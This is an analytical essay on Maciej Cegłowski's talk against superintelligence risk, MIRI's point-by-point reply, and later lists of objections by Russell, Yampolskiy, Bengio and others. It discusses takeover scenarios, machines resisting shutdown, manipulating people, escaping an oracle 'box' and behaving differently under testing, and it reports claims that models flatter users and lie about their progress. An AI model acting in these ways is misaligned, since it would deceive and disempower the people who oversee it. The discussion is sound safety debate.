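- The brain is ordinary matter, and electronics could in principle copy what it does.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than ours that evolution could not have produced directly. Evolution never made anything as fast as a motorcycle, except by first making people.
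- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it would not need years of schooling.
- Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski said that anyone who accepts all six premises must conclude that disaster follows. But the premises lead only to a machine that quickly becomes very intelligent, since none of them is about whether its goals would be good. He added the missing step afterwards, claiming that a machine's values would not resemble ours unless somebody carefully designed them to.

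His illustration was a robot that tells jokes. Its first attempts are bad, such as asking what is grey and can't swim (a castle). Its makers improve it until it is funnier than any of them and helps with its own redesign. Then they go home for the weekend, and it keeps rewriting itself. On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing, and soon everyone else is dying the same way. When people beg it to stop, it explains that it only wants to be funny, then builds spaceships to find other species to amuse. Cegłowski called this a caricature and said he wanted to vaccinate his audience against the idea. The caricature is quite faithful, because the robot has a harmless-sounding goal and no ill will.

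The talk is less faithful to Bostrom in its last premise. Matthew Gray, who replied for MIRI in January 2017, praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's full argument well but corrected this premise. Bostrom claimed that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine would want it. Gray called this a minor point, but it matters to Cegłowski's objection that his brilliant former roommate was idle. One such person would disprove a claim about every intelligent mind, but not a claim about many goals.

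Cegłowski also said Bostrom had argued that an intelligence explosion was "inevitable" given modest assumptions, when Bostrom had called it a serious possibility. He described the paperclip machine as becoming sentient, which Bostrom's argument does not require. He presented giving the machine good values that never change as the only safeguard, although Bostrom also considered ways to limit what a machine can do.

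### Eleven arguments from the inside

Cegłowski gave eleven arguments against Bostrom's reasoning, and Gray answered each of them.

| Cegłowski's argument | Gray's reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Woolly definitions: nobody can define intelligence, so it may not be something a machine can maximise | The argument can do without the word, because skill at solving problems helps in most conflicts | A good reply, though intelligence may still involve trade-offs |
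| Hawking's cat: a genius cannot talk a cat into a carrier | People are easier to persuade than cats, and a machine could hire them online | The reply is stronger |
| Einstein's cat: even an able-bodied genius would have to use force | Patient training would work instead | The reply is stronger |
| Emus: in the 1930s they defeated Australian soldiers with machine guns | Repeated contests favour the more intelligent side | Intelligence does not guarantee a quick victory |
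| Slavic pessimism: people who cannot build a secure webcam will not get a machine's ethics right first time | Designers should aim for limited machines that tolerate mistakes | A reason to worry more, not less |
| Complex motivations: a complex mind will probably have complex motives | A company can make complex plans for the simple goal of profit | Simple goals are possible, but this does not show they are likely |
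| Actual AI: progress comes from feeding data to simple networks, which leaves little to refine repeatedly | Perhaps, but useful research can start before the danger is close | Fair in 2016, weaker now that AI helps to write code for new AI |
| The roommate: a brilliant mind may prefer video games | Companies profit from capable machines, not idle ones | The reply is stronger |
| Brain surgery: surgeons cannot make themselves better by operating on their own brains | Software can edit and copy itself | Machines can change themselves more easily, but perhaps not ever faster |
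| Childhood: intelligent creatures need years of experience | A machine can absorb many lifetimes of records in a year | True of records, less so of the physical world |
| Gilligan's Island: a genius cut off from civilisation achieves little | A data centre could hold many geniuses who share what they learn | The reply covers knowledge but not factories |

Gray's reply on definitions partly misses Cegłowski's point. Gray defends Bostrom against the charge of using a word in two senses, but Cegłowski complained that nobody knows whether intelligence can keep increasing. Müller and Cannon made the charge about two senses five years later.

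On childhood, Gray imagined a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. Those 100,000 visits are about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours, by his estimate, so a machine trained on a year of the service's records would have about 50,000 years of medical experience. But the pneumonia program that Crawford and Calo described went wrong because such records show how patients fared after doctors had treated them. To learn how patients would fare without treatment, a machine may need more than a large number of records.

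#### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking could study his cat's behaviour for years and still not get it into a carrier if it did not want to go. He anticipated the objection that Hawking's disability made the example unfair, and replied that a new AI would also lack a body and would have to talk people into doing things. If the gap in intelligence were large enough, the AI might understand people no better than we understand cats.

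Gray pointed out that a machine with an internet connection can trade shares, send email, make phone calls and hire staff. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay somebody to put the cat there. People, unlike cats, also act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so the machine could persuade them with words.

In a Hacker News discussion of June 2026, a reader called the cat argument "hilariously bad", since cat owners get their cats into carriers all the time. Another explained that zookeepers spend months teaching a tiger to enter a carrier for food, then shut the door behind it on the day of travel. The keepers succeed because they can plan further ahead than the tiger.

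Cegłowski's better point was that intelligence alone does not bring an understanding of other minds. Current AI has partly got around this by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, a resource that people trying to understand cats don't have.

#### Brain surgery

Cegłowski thought a very fast intelligence explosion would require some feature of the program that can be improved again and again to make the program better at improving itself. A surgeon cannot find the part of her brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until she is the best neurosurgeon in history. Cegłowski thought this was because brains are so interconnected, and he suspected that AI would be too.

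Gray replied that this is one of the obvious differences between people and software. A program that finds a faster way to do the arithmetic in a neural network can install the change, restart and think faster. It can also give the improvement to a copy of itself. It does not have to find the part responsible for self-improvement, because faster arithmetic helps with everything it does.

Gray was right that machines can change themselves more easily than people can, but his example does not show that an intelligence explosion would follow, because each shortcut may be harder to find than the last. Trying out improvements also takes a lot of computing power. A reader in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that an AI told to build and train a hundred improved versions of itself would run out of it, and that human researchers might have used it more efficiently.

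#### Gilligan's Island

Cegłowski argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation more than to individual minds. He illustrated this with the American sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but he and his fellow castaways cannot build a boat. He also said that if we stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, they would need centuries to make another microchip.

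Gray thought this was backwards. A data centre would be more like several villages of Einsteins than one giant Einstein, and they could start with everything humanity had written down. When one of them learned something, the rest could know it almost at once.

That answers the point about knowledge, but the chip designers' main difficulty would be the lack of a factory. A village of Einsteins on the same island would also need mines, chemicals, machine tools and electricity. Identical Einsteins would also tend to make the same mistakes, while a civilisation benefits from people who think differently. Hanson similarly doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. However, Cegłowski's island is a poor model of a machine that is connected to the world economy and can buy what it needs. The machine's dependence on suppliers would give people some power over it as long as they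 noticed what it was doing and were willing to stop selling to it.

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski then asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door. They say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the Great Upbeaming. Taking the inside view means judging the claim by its arguments. You question the visitors for an hour, and they have an excellent answer to everything. Taking the outside view means considering who holds the belief and how similar beliefs have turned out. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult, however good their arguments seem.

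Cegłowski had personal reasons for distrusting a good argument. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracy theories, and he sometimes stopped under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He said stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling. Many of the people who believe in it are so clever that they can win any argument about it, and he wondered whether their cleverness made them easier to convert.

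Cegłowski supported this with an idea from Scott Alexander, the blogger who later reviewed *Human Compatible*. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2013) describes a habit of refusing to be persuaded by arguments one cannot judge. In a later version of the essay, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other eccentric historians, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. They could not all be right about what lay behind the story of Noah's flood, so he decided he was gullible about ancient history and should trust the professors.

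The reasoning is sound as a matter of probability. Suppose you give a strange theory a 1% chance of being true and then hear a convincing case for it. If 90% of true theories of this kind have a convincing case but only 10% of false ones do, the chance rises to about 8%. If 90% of false ones have one too, the chance stays at 1%, because you were equally likely to hear a convincing case whether the theory was true or false.

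But Alexander restricts his rule to fields where he knows little and bad arguments are notoriously persuasive. In most cases he still trusts his own reason. He also thinks some people should never learn this kind of helplessness, because only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. He distrusts some of the reasoning in Bostrom's other work, including the argument that we live in a computer simulation. He says nobody he knows can refute that argument, or Pascal's mugging, and nobody fully lives by them.

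Anyone who follows Alexander's example still has to find out what the experts believe, which was not easy in 2016. Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…*, a sympathetic response to the talk, warned of what might happen if people ignored "the skeptical consensus of AI experts". In the same month, Gray named ten AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Francesca Rossi, as evidence that concern about AI looked respectable even from outside. Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that neither side had a consensus. On average, the most-cited authors it surveyed gave an existential catastrophe an 8% chance, which is too low to count as agreement with Bostrom but too high for dismissal.

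### Gods, heroes and flashlights

Most of Cegłowski's outside arguments concern what belief in superintelligence does to the people who hold it. He called it a religion that lets committed atheists keep the comforts of faith, because they can imagine building a God instead of believing that one already exists. The machine would be all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or a devil, depending on how carefully somebody had checked the code. He added that believers feel great urgency and need money.

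Cegłowski counted four routes to immortality. A friendly machine might keep people young, copy their brains into a computer, or reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories. If we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups. A science-fiction writer who endorsed the talk on Boing Boing had likewise described the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence quickly advances beyond human reach, as a spiritual belief system that can pass for a scientific prediction. The writer thought it appealed to rich people because it made their privileges seem to serve a better future.

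Gray replied that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it, and that we have to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart. He also thought beliefs that often go together can be held separately. Someone can worry about controlling AI and still think nanotechnology is infeasible and colonising the galaxy is a waste of money. Gray himself doubts that we live in a simulation.

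The religious comparison fits optimists like Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects never to die, better than it fits Bostrom, whose book offers little comfort. It also depends on a more godlike machine than the argument requires. One reader on Hacker News had heard only sceptics talk of building God, and thought most believers pictured something closer to a chess computer that could think about other things. Urgency and requests for money prove little, since people who warn about floods and epidemics also want funds quickly. The comparison does explain why some people might accept the idea too easily. Readers who notice that the prospect of living for ever makes the argument more attractive have good reason to check it again.

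Cegłowski thought religious conviction leads to comic-book ethics, in which a few heroes must save the world with technology and clever thinking. He complained that his industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that nobody wanted to be Robin. Gray answered that he wanted many more researchers to work on the problem and did not mind who got the credit. He hoped that in ten years it would feel like normal research. Nearly ten years later, AI companies employ people to study how their models misbehave. Much of this work is designing tests and writing up the results, which would probably suit people content with a supporting role.

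Cegłowski thought the most harmful effect of the belief was what he called AI cosplay, in which people start to behave like the machine they fear. He thought believers in Silicon Valley were working through Bostrom's list of the skills a machine would need to take over the world, such as social manipulation and hacking. He compared them to children playing with a flashlight in a tent, frightened by their own shadows.

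His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Cegłowski said Altman had teams working on how to reinvent cities and was secretly trying to swing the American election. He predicted that such behaviour would provoke a backlash from people who do not like to be manipulated. He did not mention that Altman had helped found OpenAI the year before. Altman now runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When the talk circulated again in 2026, a reader on Hacker News quoted the passage and added, "How right the author was." Another reader thought manipulation was no longer the only reason for the backlash.

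Cegłowski now seems to have judged well who would become powerful. The passage is weaker as evidence that fear of AI makes people seek power, since every industry has ambitious people. Gray saw no sign that people who worried about AI were worse in this respect than other programmers. He added that nobody would set the nuclear safety budget based on their opinion of Leo Szilard's temperament. If Cegłowski was right about Altman, Bostrom's readers have more to worry about, because a man who behaves like a power-seeking machine is in charge of building very capable AI.

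### Silicon Valley's self-portrait

A year later, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang developed the idea of the frightening shadow in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed. The essay starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, destroys civilisation and turns the Earth's surface into strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, and Chiang asked why so many technologists do not. He answered that they already work in organisations that behave this way. In his view, the AI does what every start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly.

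Chiang had once found it odd that these imaginary machines could solve any problem but lacked insight, by which he meant the ability to ask whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them have insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He rejected the theory that technology companies deliberately spread fear of AI to distract people from the companies' own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would then be issuing the loudest warnings, and he was fairly complacent. Chiang concluded that the fear was sincere but that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He worried much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent machines.

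Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that companies and superintelligent machines might have a lot in common, since both could pursue one goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he did not see how the likeness proved that only the companies were real. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants will never exist. Häggström (2018) similarly called Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur.

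Alexander, a psychiatrist, was particularly wary of diagnosing a whole region with projection, the habit of attributing one's own faults to others. To show that anyone can make such a diagnosis, he suggested that perhaps Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because star physicists suck money out of the humanities. He also noted that many film stars speak out about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved appallingly, but we do not infer that the warming is a projection of their guilt.

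Alexander also corrected Chiang's history. Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky developed the worry about superintelligence, and Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it, before the technology industry and its billionaires took it up. Chiang could reply that he was explaining why the idea became so popular in Silicon Valley, not where it started. Alexander's Hollywood parallel is also less exact than he thinks. He says the only difference is that we are already convinced about global warming, but we are convinced because scientists have measured it.

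Chiang's own example weakens his argument more than Alexander's parodies do. If a company can pursue profit without insight even though its employees have it, then a very capable system can pursue a narrow goal that many of its parts would reject, which is close to what Bostrom claims about machines. Alexander made a related point about Facebook. The people who work there know that people enjoy meeting their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

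Alexander told a commenter that he would answer Chiang's case against the danger itself if Chiang ever made one. Chiang later published an essay in the New Yorker arguing that computers won't make themselves smarter. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he found the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions. He was still skeptical in Perrigo's profile of him for Time, where he called the self-improving computer "a really interesting story idea" and found it jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen.

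### When to trust the outside view

Gray's general answer to the outside arguments was that they work equally well against unusual but true claims. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history has done so. A clown who says that two and two make four looks just as silly as one who says they make five, so mocking the clown doesn't show whether the answer is right.

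Gray accepted that a strange appearance is some evidence against an idea, but he thought it should stop mattering much once we have heard the arguments, just as a doctor can ignore a patient's family history of a disease after a reliable test for it. This assumes we can judge the arguments, and Cegłowski's point was that he often could not. Gray's advice is useful to an AI researcher with a free month, but not much use to someone who has only an hour with the robed visitors in Cegłowski's example.

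A failed prophecy shows the outside view at its best. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date they had worked out from the Book of Daniel. Their neighbours could doubt the date without checking the arithmetic, because people had been calculating the end of the world from scripture for centuries and every date that had passed was wrong.

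Would-be aviators also had a terrible record in 1903, but the Wrights had already flown gliders and measured the lift of different wings in a wind tunnel, and an observer could see how their method differed from those that had failed. The outside view deserves the most weight when earlier believers used the same method and we cannot judge the new argument for ourselves, and less weight as other evidence accumulates.

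It is still unclear what to compare superintelligence with. Predictions of it look hopeless beside religious prophecies, but much better beside the warnings of physicists who thought an atomic bomb was possible. The record of doomsday predictions is also less informative than it seems. Every prediction of imminent human extinction has failed so far, but nobody would be here to count one that had come true. The record shows that people often predict the end for bad reasons, but it doesn't show how likely the end is.

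Some of the talk's claims are also about a question other than whether believers in superintelligence are right. If the belief makes people arrogant, that is a good reason not to give them too much power, even if they are right. Similarly, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* acknowledges that there is a lot to say about Yudkowsky as a person but dismisses it as not worth discussing when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction.

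Gray preferred to look for cruxes, which are claims that would change a person's mind about the larger question if they turned out to be false. He said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of these five:

1. A machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
3. That ability can also feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
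4. Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that roughly maximise whatever objective they are given.
5. Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so a general problem-solver would be easier to build without them.

Of the five claims, the one about doubling times is the most open to challenge. Hanson and Thorstad both give good reasons to doubt it, and a reader can expect doublings to take years and still think superintelligence dangerous. Gray conceded more to Cegłowski than Bostrom's argument required by making it a crux. The claim about economic incentives looks stronger than it did in 2017, because companies now compete to sell AI agents, though it is less clear that those agents maximise anything. All five claims are about machines rather than the people who believe in the danger, so a critic has to rebut them with arguments about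 machines.

### What experiments can reach

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was enjoyable to think about and impossible to test. He said people could build crystal palaces of thought, climb inside and pull up the ladder behind them. He did not want people who were confident in conclusions reached by long chains of abstract reasoning to run a culture.

Gray made his biggest concession on this point, calling the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". MIRI tried to reduce it by stating ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. Its researchers would ask, for instance, how they would solve a problem if they had unlimited computing power. This leaves out the engineering and makes the idea simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where a colleague can see if it is wrong. The method can reveal a contradiction,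 but not whether a real machine would behave like the one on the whiteboard.

People have kept returning to the talk. It drew 580 comments on Hacker News in December 2016 and another 248 in November 2018. The podcast Doom Debates broadcast a rebuttal in 2024. Hacker News readers discussed the talk again on 1 June 2026, and one wrote that the argument from actual AI "didn't age well". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it again that month and quoted the line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation left out Cegłowski's qualifier, "given our current technology", and the technology has changed a great deal since the talk.

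Researchers can now run experiments on several parts of the argument, and the results could count against either side. They can reward a model for the wrong thing and see whether it becomes skilful anyway, which bears on whether a system can be intelligent without having good goals. They can threaten a model with shutdown and vary the circumstances, as in the studies that the Human Progress writer and his critics argued about. AI companies can measure how much their models speed up work on the next ones.

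The experiments have limits. Hacker News readers disagreed about what recent models show. One thought AI had been easier to align with human wishes than people feared. Another replied that current models flatter users, lie about their progress and behave differently when they notice they are being tested. If that change in behaviour is common, a good test result may show only that the model recognised the test.

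Nobody can yet test how a machine much more intelligent than people would behave. Gray compared sandcastles, where a failed experiment does no harm, with aeroplanes, where it can kill the test pilot. Most current AI experiments are more like sandcastles, because people can switch off the model and try again. Cegłowski's comparison with string theory therefore no longer fits much of the research on AI risk. It still fits the step from the models that researchers can study to a superintelligence, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on that step.

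## Published lists of objections and answers

MIRI's point-by-point reply to Cegłowski is one of a small genre of texts that collect the usual objections and answer each in turn. Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, an early example, answers nine objections to the idea that machines could think, including one from theology and one from extrasensory perception. Later lists mostly address objections to the idea that very capable machines would be dangerous. Newcomers can use these lists to find the standard answer to an objection quickly. But the compilers, nearly all of whom think the danger is serious, choose which objections count as standard and how to word them.

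### How the compilers worked

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark presented some of the objections as myths, which labels them false before he argues against them. In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, Russell sorted objections he had read in articles or heard at conferences into three kinds. The first is denial that there is a real problem. The second is deflection, in which people accept the problem but advise doing nothing because it is insoluble, less important than something else, or better left unmentioned. The third is a quick remedy that begins "can't we just". Alexander's *Book Review* calls this chapter a highlight of the book.

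In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew on the published literature and on earlier lists, including Turing's and Russell's. He gave most objections only a few sentences. In a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) grouped objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion".

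Yoshua Bengio wrote from experience of arguing in public, often with his friend Yann LeCun. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote both sides of a dialogue between a doubter and someone who was worried. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published a year later, addresses each group of doubters separately, under headings that mostly begin "For those who think". Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, chose three arguments from the popular media, including the distraction argument, and rewrote them as numbered premises.

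| List | Source of the objections | Sorted by | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Articles and conferences | Denial, deflection or quick remedy | 13 headings |
| Yampolskiy, 2021 | Literature and earlier lists | Subject, in six classes | 35, with 25 more left for later |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023 | Literature | Type of mistake | Dozens, under broad headings |
| Bengio, 2024 | Debates and conversations | What the doubter believes | 13 |
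| Swoboda and colleagues, 2025 | Popular media | Three separate arguments | 3 |

### What the lists include and omit

Yampolskiy's two surveys overlap heavily, so only the first appears in this comparison. "Named" means that the compiler mentions an objection without answering it.

| Objection | Russell | Yampolskiy | Bengio | Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | Named | Answered | Answered | Answered |
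| Superintelligence is impossible | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| It is too far off | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| Machines will not seek power unless people build them to | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| Intelligence brings good values | Answered | Answered | Answered | No |
| We can switch it off | Answered | Answered | No | Answered |
| Machines cannot be conscious | No | Answered | Answered | No |
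| Intelligence is not one quantity | Answered | Named | No | No |
| The argument is a Pascal's mugging | No | No | Answered | No |
| It is science fiction | No | Named | No | No |
| Believers resemble a cult | No | Named | No | No |

Only the complaint about priorities appears in all four lists. The charge that the danger is science fiction and the argument from the outside view are missing from most of them, perhaps because both are more about the people who believe in the danger than about machines.

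Yampolskiy left some of the better objections for later. He answered the claim that a machine without a body can't hurt anyone, but postponed five of Kevin Kelly's claims about intelligence, including the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell answered Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

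Pascal's mugging is a worse omission, because Yampolskiy uses the reasoning that critics call by that name. He replies to people who think superintelligence has only a tiny chance of existing that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", counts against them. Bengio avoids this mistake. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction, and says that 5% is too high for the argument to count as Pascal's mugging. He admits that such figures are subjective and compares them to economists' long-range forecasts, which some readers will also distrust.

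Six of Bengio's thirteen headings concern policy, which had a much smaller place in Russell's chapter. Some people want developers to publish the code of very powerful AI because they expect good people's machines to outnumber bad people's. Bengio replies that numbers may not help if attack is easier than defence. Someone who releases a new germ has to succeed only once, and the germ spreads while the defenders look for a cure. He tells people who fear losing a race with China that a superintelligence out of control would threaten every country. That gives both sides a reason to want a treaty, but he concedes that software is easy to hide, which makes a treaty hard to enforce. He suggests monitoring the most advanced chips instead, since very few companies can make them.

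### Can't we just switch it off?

In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Russell says the most common response among AI researchers may be that we could just switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too and taken precautions, since it could not achieve its objective once it was off. He compares trying to switch it off to trying to beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

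The comparison assumes that the machine is also skilled at preventing people from switching it off. AlphaGo has no such skill, so a player who was losing to it could unplug it. Russell's answer therefore applies only to a machine that understands its own situation and can act on it. He accepts that people had a good chance of switching off, correcting and restarting the less capable machines of the past. The practical question is whether people would notice the danger while the switch still worked.

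Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version of this objection, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to do several things:

- build it
- give up control of the resources it needs
- automate the whole economy
- let it use weapons of mass destruction
- fail to shut it down.

They could change course at any of these points. Supporters of the argument add that a machine dependent on people for electricity and chips would have a reason to keep them alive, as we do with the plants that make our oxygen.

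Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get resources by trading on financial markets, or by manipulating people with convincing fake videos. This is a reasonable answer about the later checkpoints, but it does not affect the first, because a machine cannot manipulate anyone before it exists. The answer about resources is also incomplete. Money can buy chips only while people are making them, so a machine that killed everyone too early would soon run out of chips. It would therefore have a reason to wait, but not to spare people permanently. Bengio worries about the point when AI could control robots that did all the physical work.

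### Can't we just put it in a box?

Russell takes this proposal more seriously. He considers an "oracle", a system that can read all the information people have but can only answer questions, with yes, no or a probability. It would have no direct access to the internet. Its owners would have to do without robots and personal assistants, but they could still ask whether an infection causes Alzheimer's disease.

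Russell sees three difficulties. The oracle would try to understand its surroundings, including the people who question it. Because its objective is to give accurate answers in reasonable time, it would have a reason to break out and acquire more computing power. And nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure even against ordinary people.

The objective would also give the oracle a reason to influence its questioners. Suppose it answers 99% of easy questions correctly but only 60% of hard ones, and people ask equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is about 80%. It could raise that to 99% by getting people to ask only easy questions, without reasoning any better.

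A thousand yes-or-no answers carry about as much information as 125 typed characters, so an oracle limited to them has little room to persuade a guard to release it. But a single answer can still matter a great deal. One of Russell's sample questions is whether to ban autonomous weapons, and a government that trusted the oracle might change its policy because of the answer.

Russell suggests building the oracle so that it can give only conclusions that follow from its information, and checking this mathematically. Even then, the part that decides which calculations to do first would still benefit from more computing power. Despite these problems, he does not reject oracles. At a workshop in Berkeley in 2018, when asked what he would do if he knew that superintelligence was less than ten years away, he said he would persuade developers to build an oracle instead of a machine that acts in the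 world. He thought an oracle would be easier to control and still worth trillions of dollars. Companies have since done the opposite and sell agents that browse the web and send email.

### Can't we just merge with it?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to people joining their brains to computers. Elon Musk recommends this as a defence against AI, because the AI would then be part of us and not a rival. His company Neuralink is working on a device to connect brains to computers.

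Russell describes two technical obstacles. Engineers have to attach a device to brain tissue and supply it with power, and nobody understands how the brain carries out its higher functions well enough to know where to connect it. He thinks both may be solvable. Electronic implants are shrinking, and brains are good at adapting to them. People with an artificial inner ear learn to make sense of its signals, although its designers never worked out exactly how the natural one analyses sound.

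His main objection is that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This is a good reason to dislike the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. He could have based a stronger answer on Kurzweil's own forecast that the artificial part of the mind will become capable enough to fully model the biological part. If so, the artificial part would make most of the decisions, and its makers would still have to give it the right goals. Anyone who refused the surgery would also face both the machines and the people who had merged with them.

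### Easy targets

A list of objections can make sceptics look foolish if it includes ones that few of them would defend. Russell lists five "instantly regrettable remarks" by well-known AI researchers, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. His refutations are correct, but he withholds the researchers' names to spare them embarrassment, so readers cannot check the wording or the context.

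Yampolskiy names eight of Cegłowski's arguments and calls them too weak to describe, although he also counts Cegłowski's talk among the lists he built on. One of the eight is the argument from *Gilligan's Island*, which contains a sound point about factories.

Thinking Complete's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) argues that the quality of arguments for AI safety matters much more than their number, because weak arguments are easy to make up and a single strong one can outweigh them all. The same is true of objections, so refuting many weak ones does not answer a strong one.

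Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that the objections usually fall far short of it. This is sensible for deciding whether to take precautions, but it is a poor test of whether an objection has any force, since an objection could halve the risk without meeting that standard.

Answering objections separately can also hide their combined weight. Suppose there are three independent objections, each with a one in three chance of being right, and that a catastrophe won't happen if any of them is right. A compiler could truthfully say that each is probably wrong. But the chance that all three are wrong is 8 in 27, or about 30%, so a catastrophe is less likely than not. Bengio could fairly reply that 30% is still far too high.

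Swoboda and colleagues give a more careful account of an objection they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, foolish or malicious, and because we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, we need not spend much on studying a takeover by machines.

They agree that many serious risks come from human failings, but doubt that all of them do. Several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. A defender could call that careless too, but if every accident with a machine counts as human frailty, the argument doesn't help us identify which failings to correct, and finding out might require studying takeovers. The reply gives readers a clearer idea of what the objection gets right than a two-sentence refutation usually does.

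### Calling it denial

Yampolskiy's definition of AI risk denial, borrowed from discussions of climate change, includes "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He accepts that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. But he appeals mainly to the consensus of the AI safety community, where most people already take the danger seriously.

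He also treats consensus inconsistently. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes the claim but adds that it would be irrelevant even if true, because voting does not settle scientific facts. If expert agreement is irrelevant when it favours sceptics, it cannot be a reason to call them deniers.

Yampolskiy divides sceptics into six types: people outside the field, AI experts without expertise in safety, professional sceptics, people who have not read the literature, people who have heard only weak arguments, and people with a bias or a financial interest. He has no category for an informed person who has read the best arguments and found them unconvincing. Some of his suspicions are reasonable, since people who earn their living from AI have a motive to play down its dangers. He also quotes many insults from sceptics, including "fearmongers" and "AI weenies".

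The label affects what he recommends. He repeats Seth Baum's suggestions for preventing misinformation about superintelligence and says they would also help reduce scepticism. The suggestions include passing laws and damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation. These would be harsh measures to use against sceptics, who may be right.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say in their introduction that they hope to reveal the critics' motives implicitly. Later they say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda.

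Russell judges motives as well. He rightly complains that people who say "we're the experts" are attacking the messenger. He mentions a magazine article that claimed real AI researchers were not worried, based on interviews with four researchers who had all said that long-term safety was important. But he then attributes another group's doubts about superhuman machines to tribalism, which is also an attack on the messenger.

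A report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He left out "probably" and turned a remark about a race of robots into a claim about all advanced AI. He was right that the report gave no evidence for this remark.

### Pinker's objection, before and after

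An objection can change when it is put into a list, as Steven Pinker's complaint about foolish machines shows. His own wording, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reproduce in a footnote, has two parts. First, people would have to be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic" that they gave it control of the universe without testing it. Second, the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

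Russell quotes only the part of Pinker's complaint about the stupid machine. He replies, as Bostrom's defenders do, that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. This is a good answer, and Russell also finds something useful in the complaint. People notice when they have displeased others and usually try to avoid it, and he wants to build machines with a similar concern. But his answer doesn't address the part about testing, which concerns engineers and would still need a reply even if Russell were entirely right about machines.

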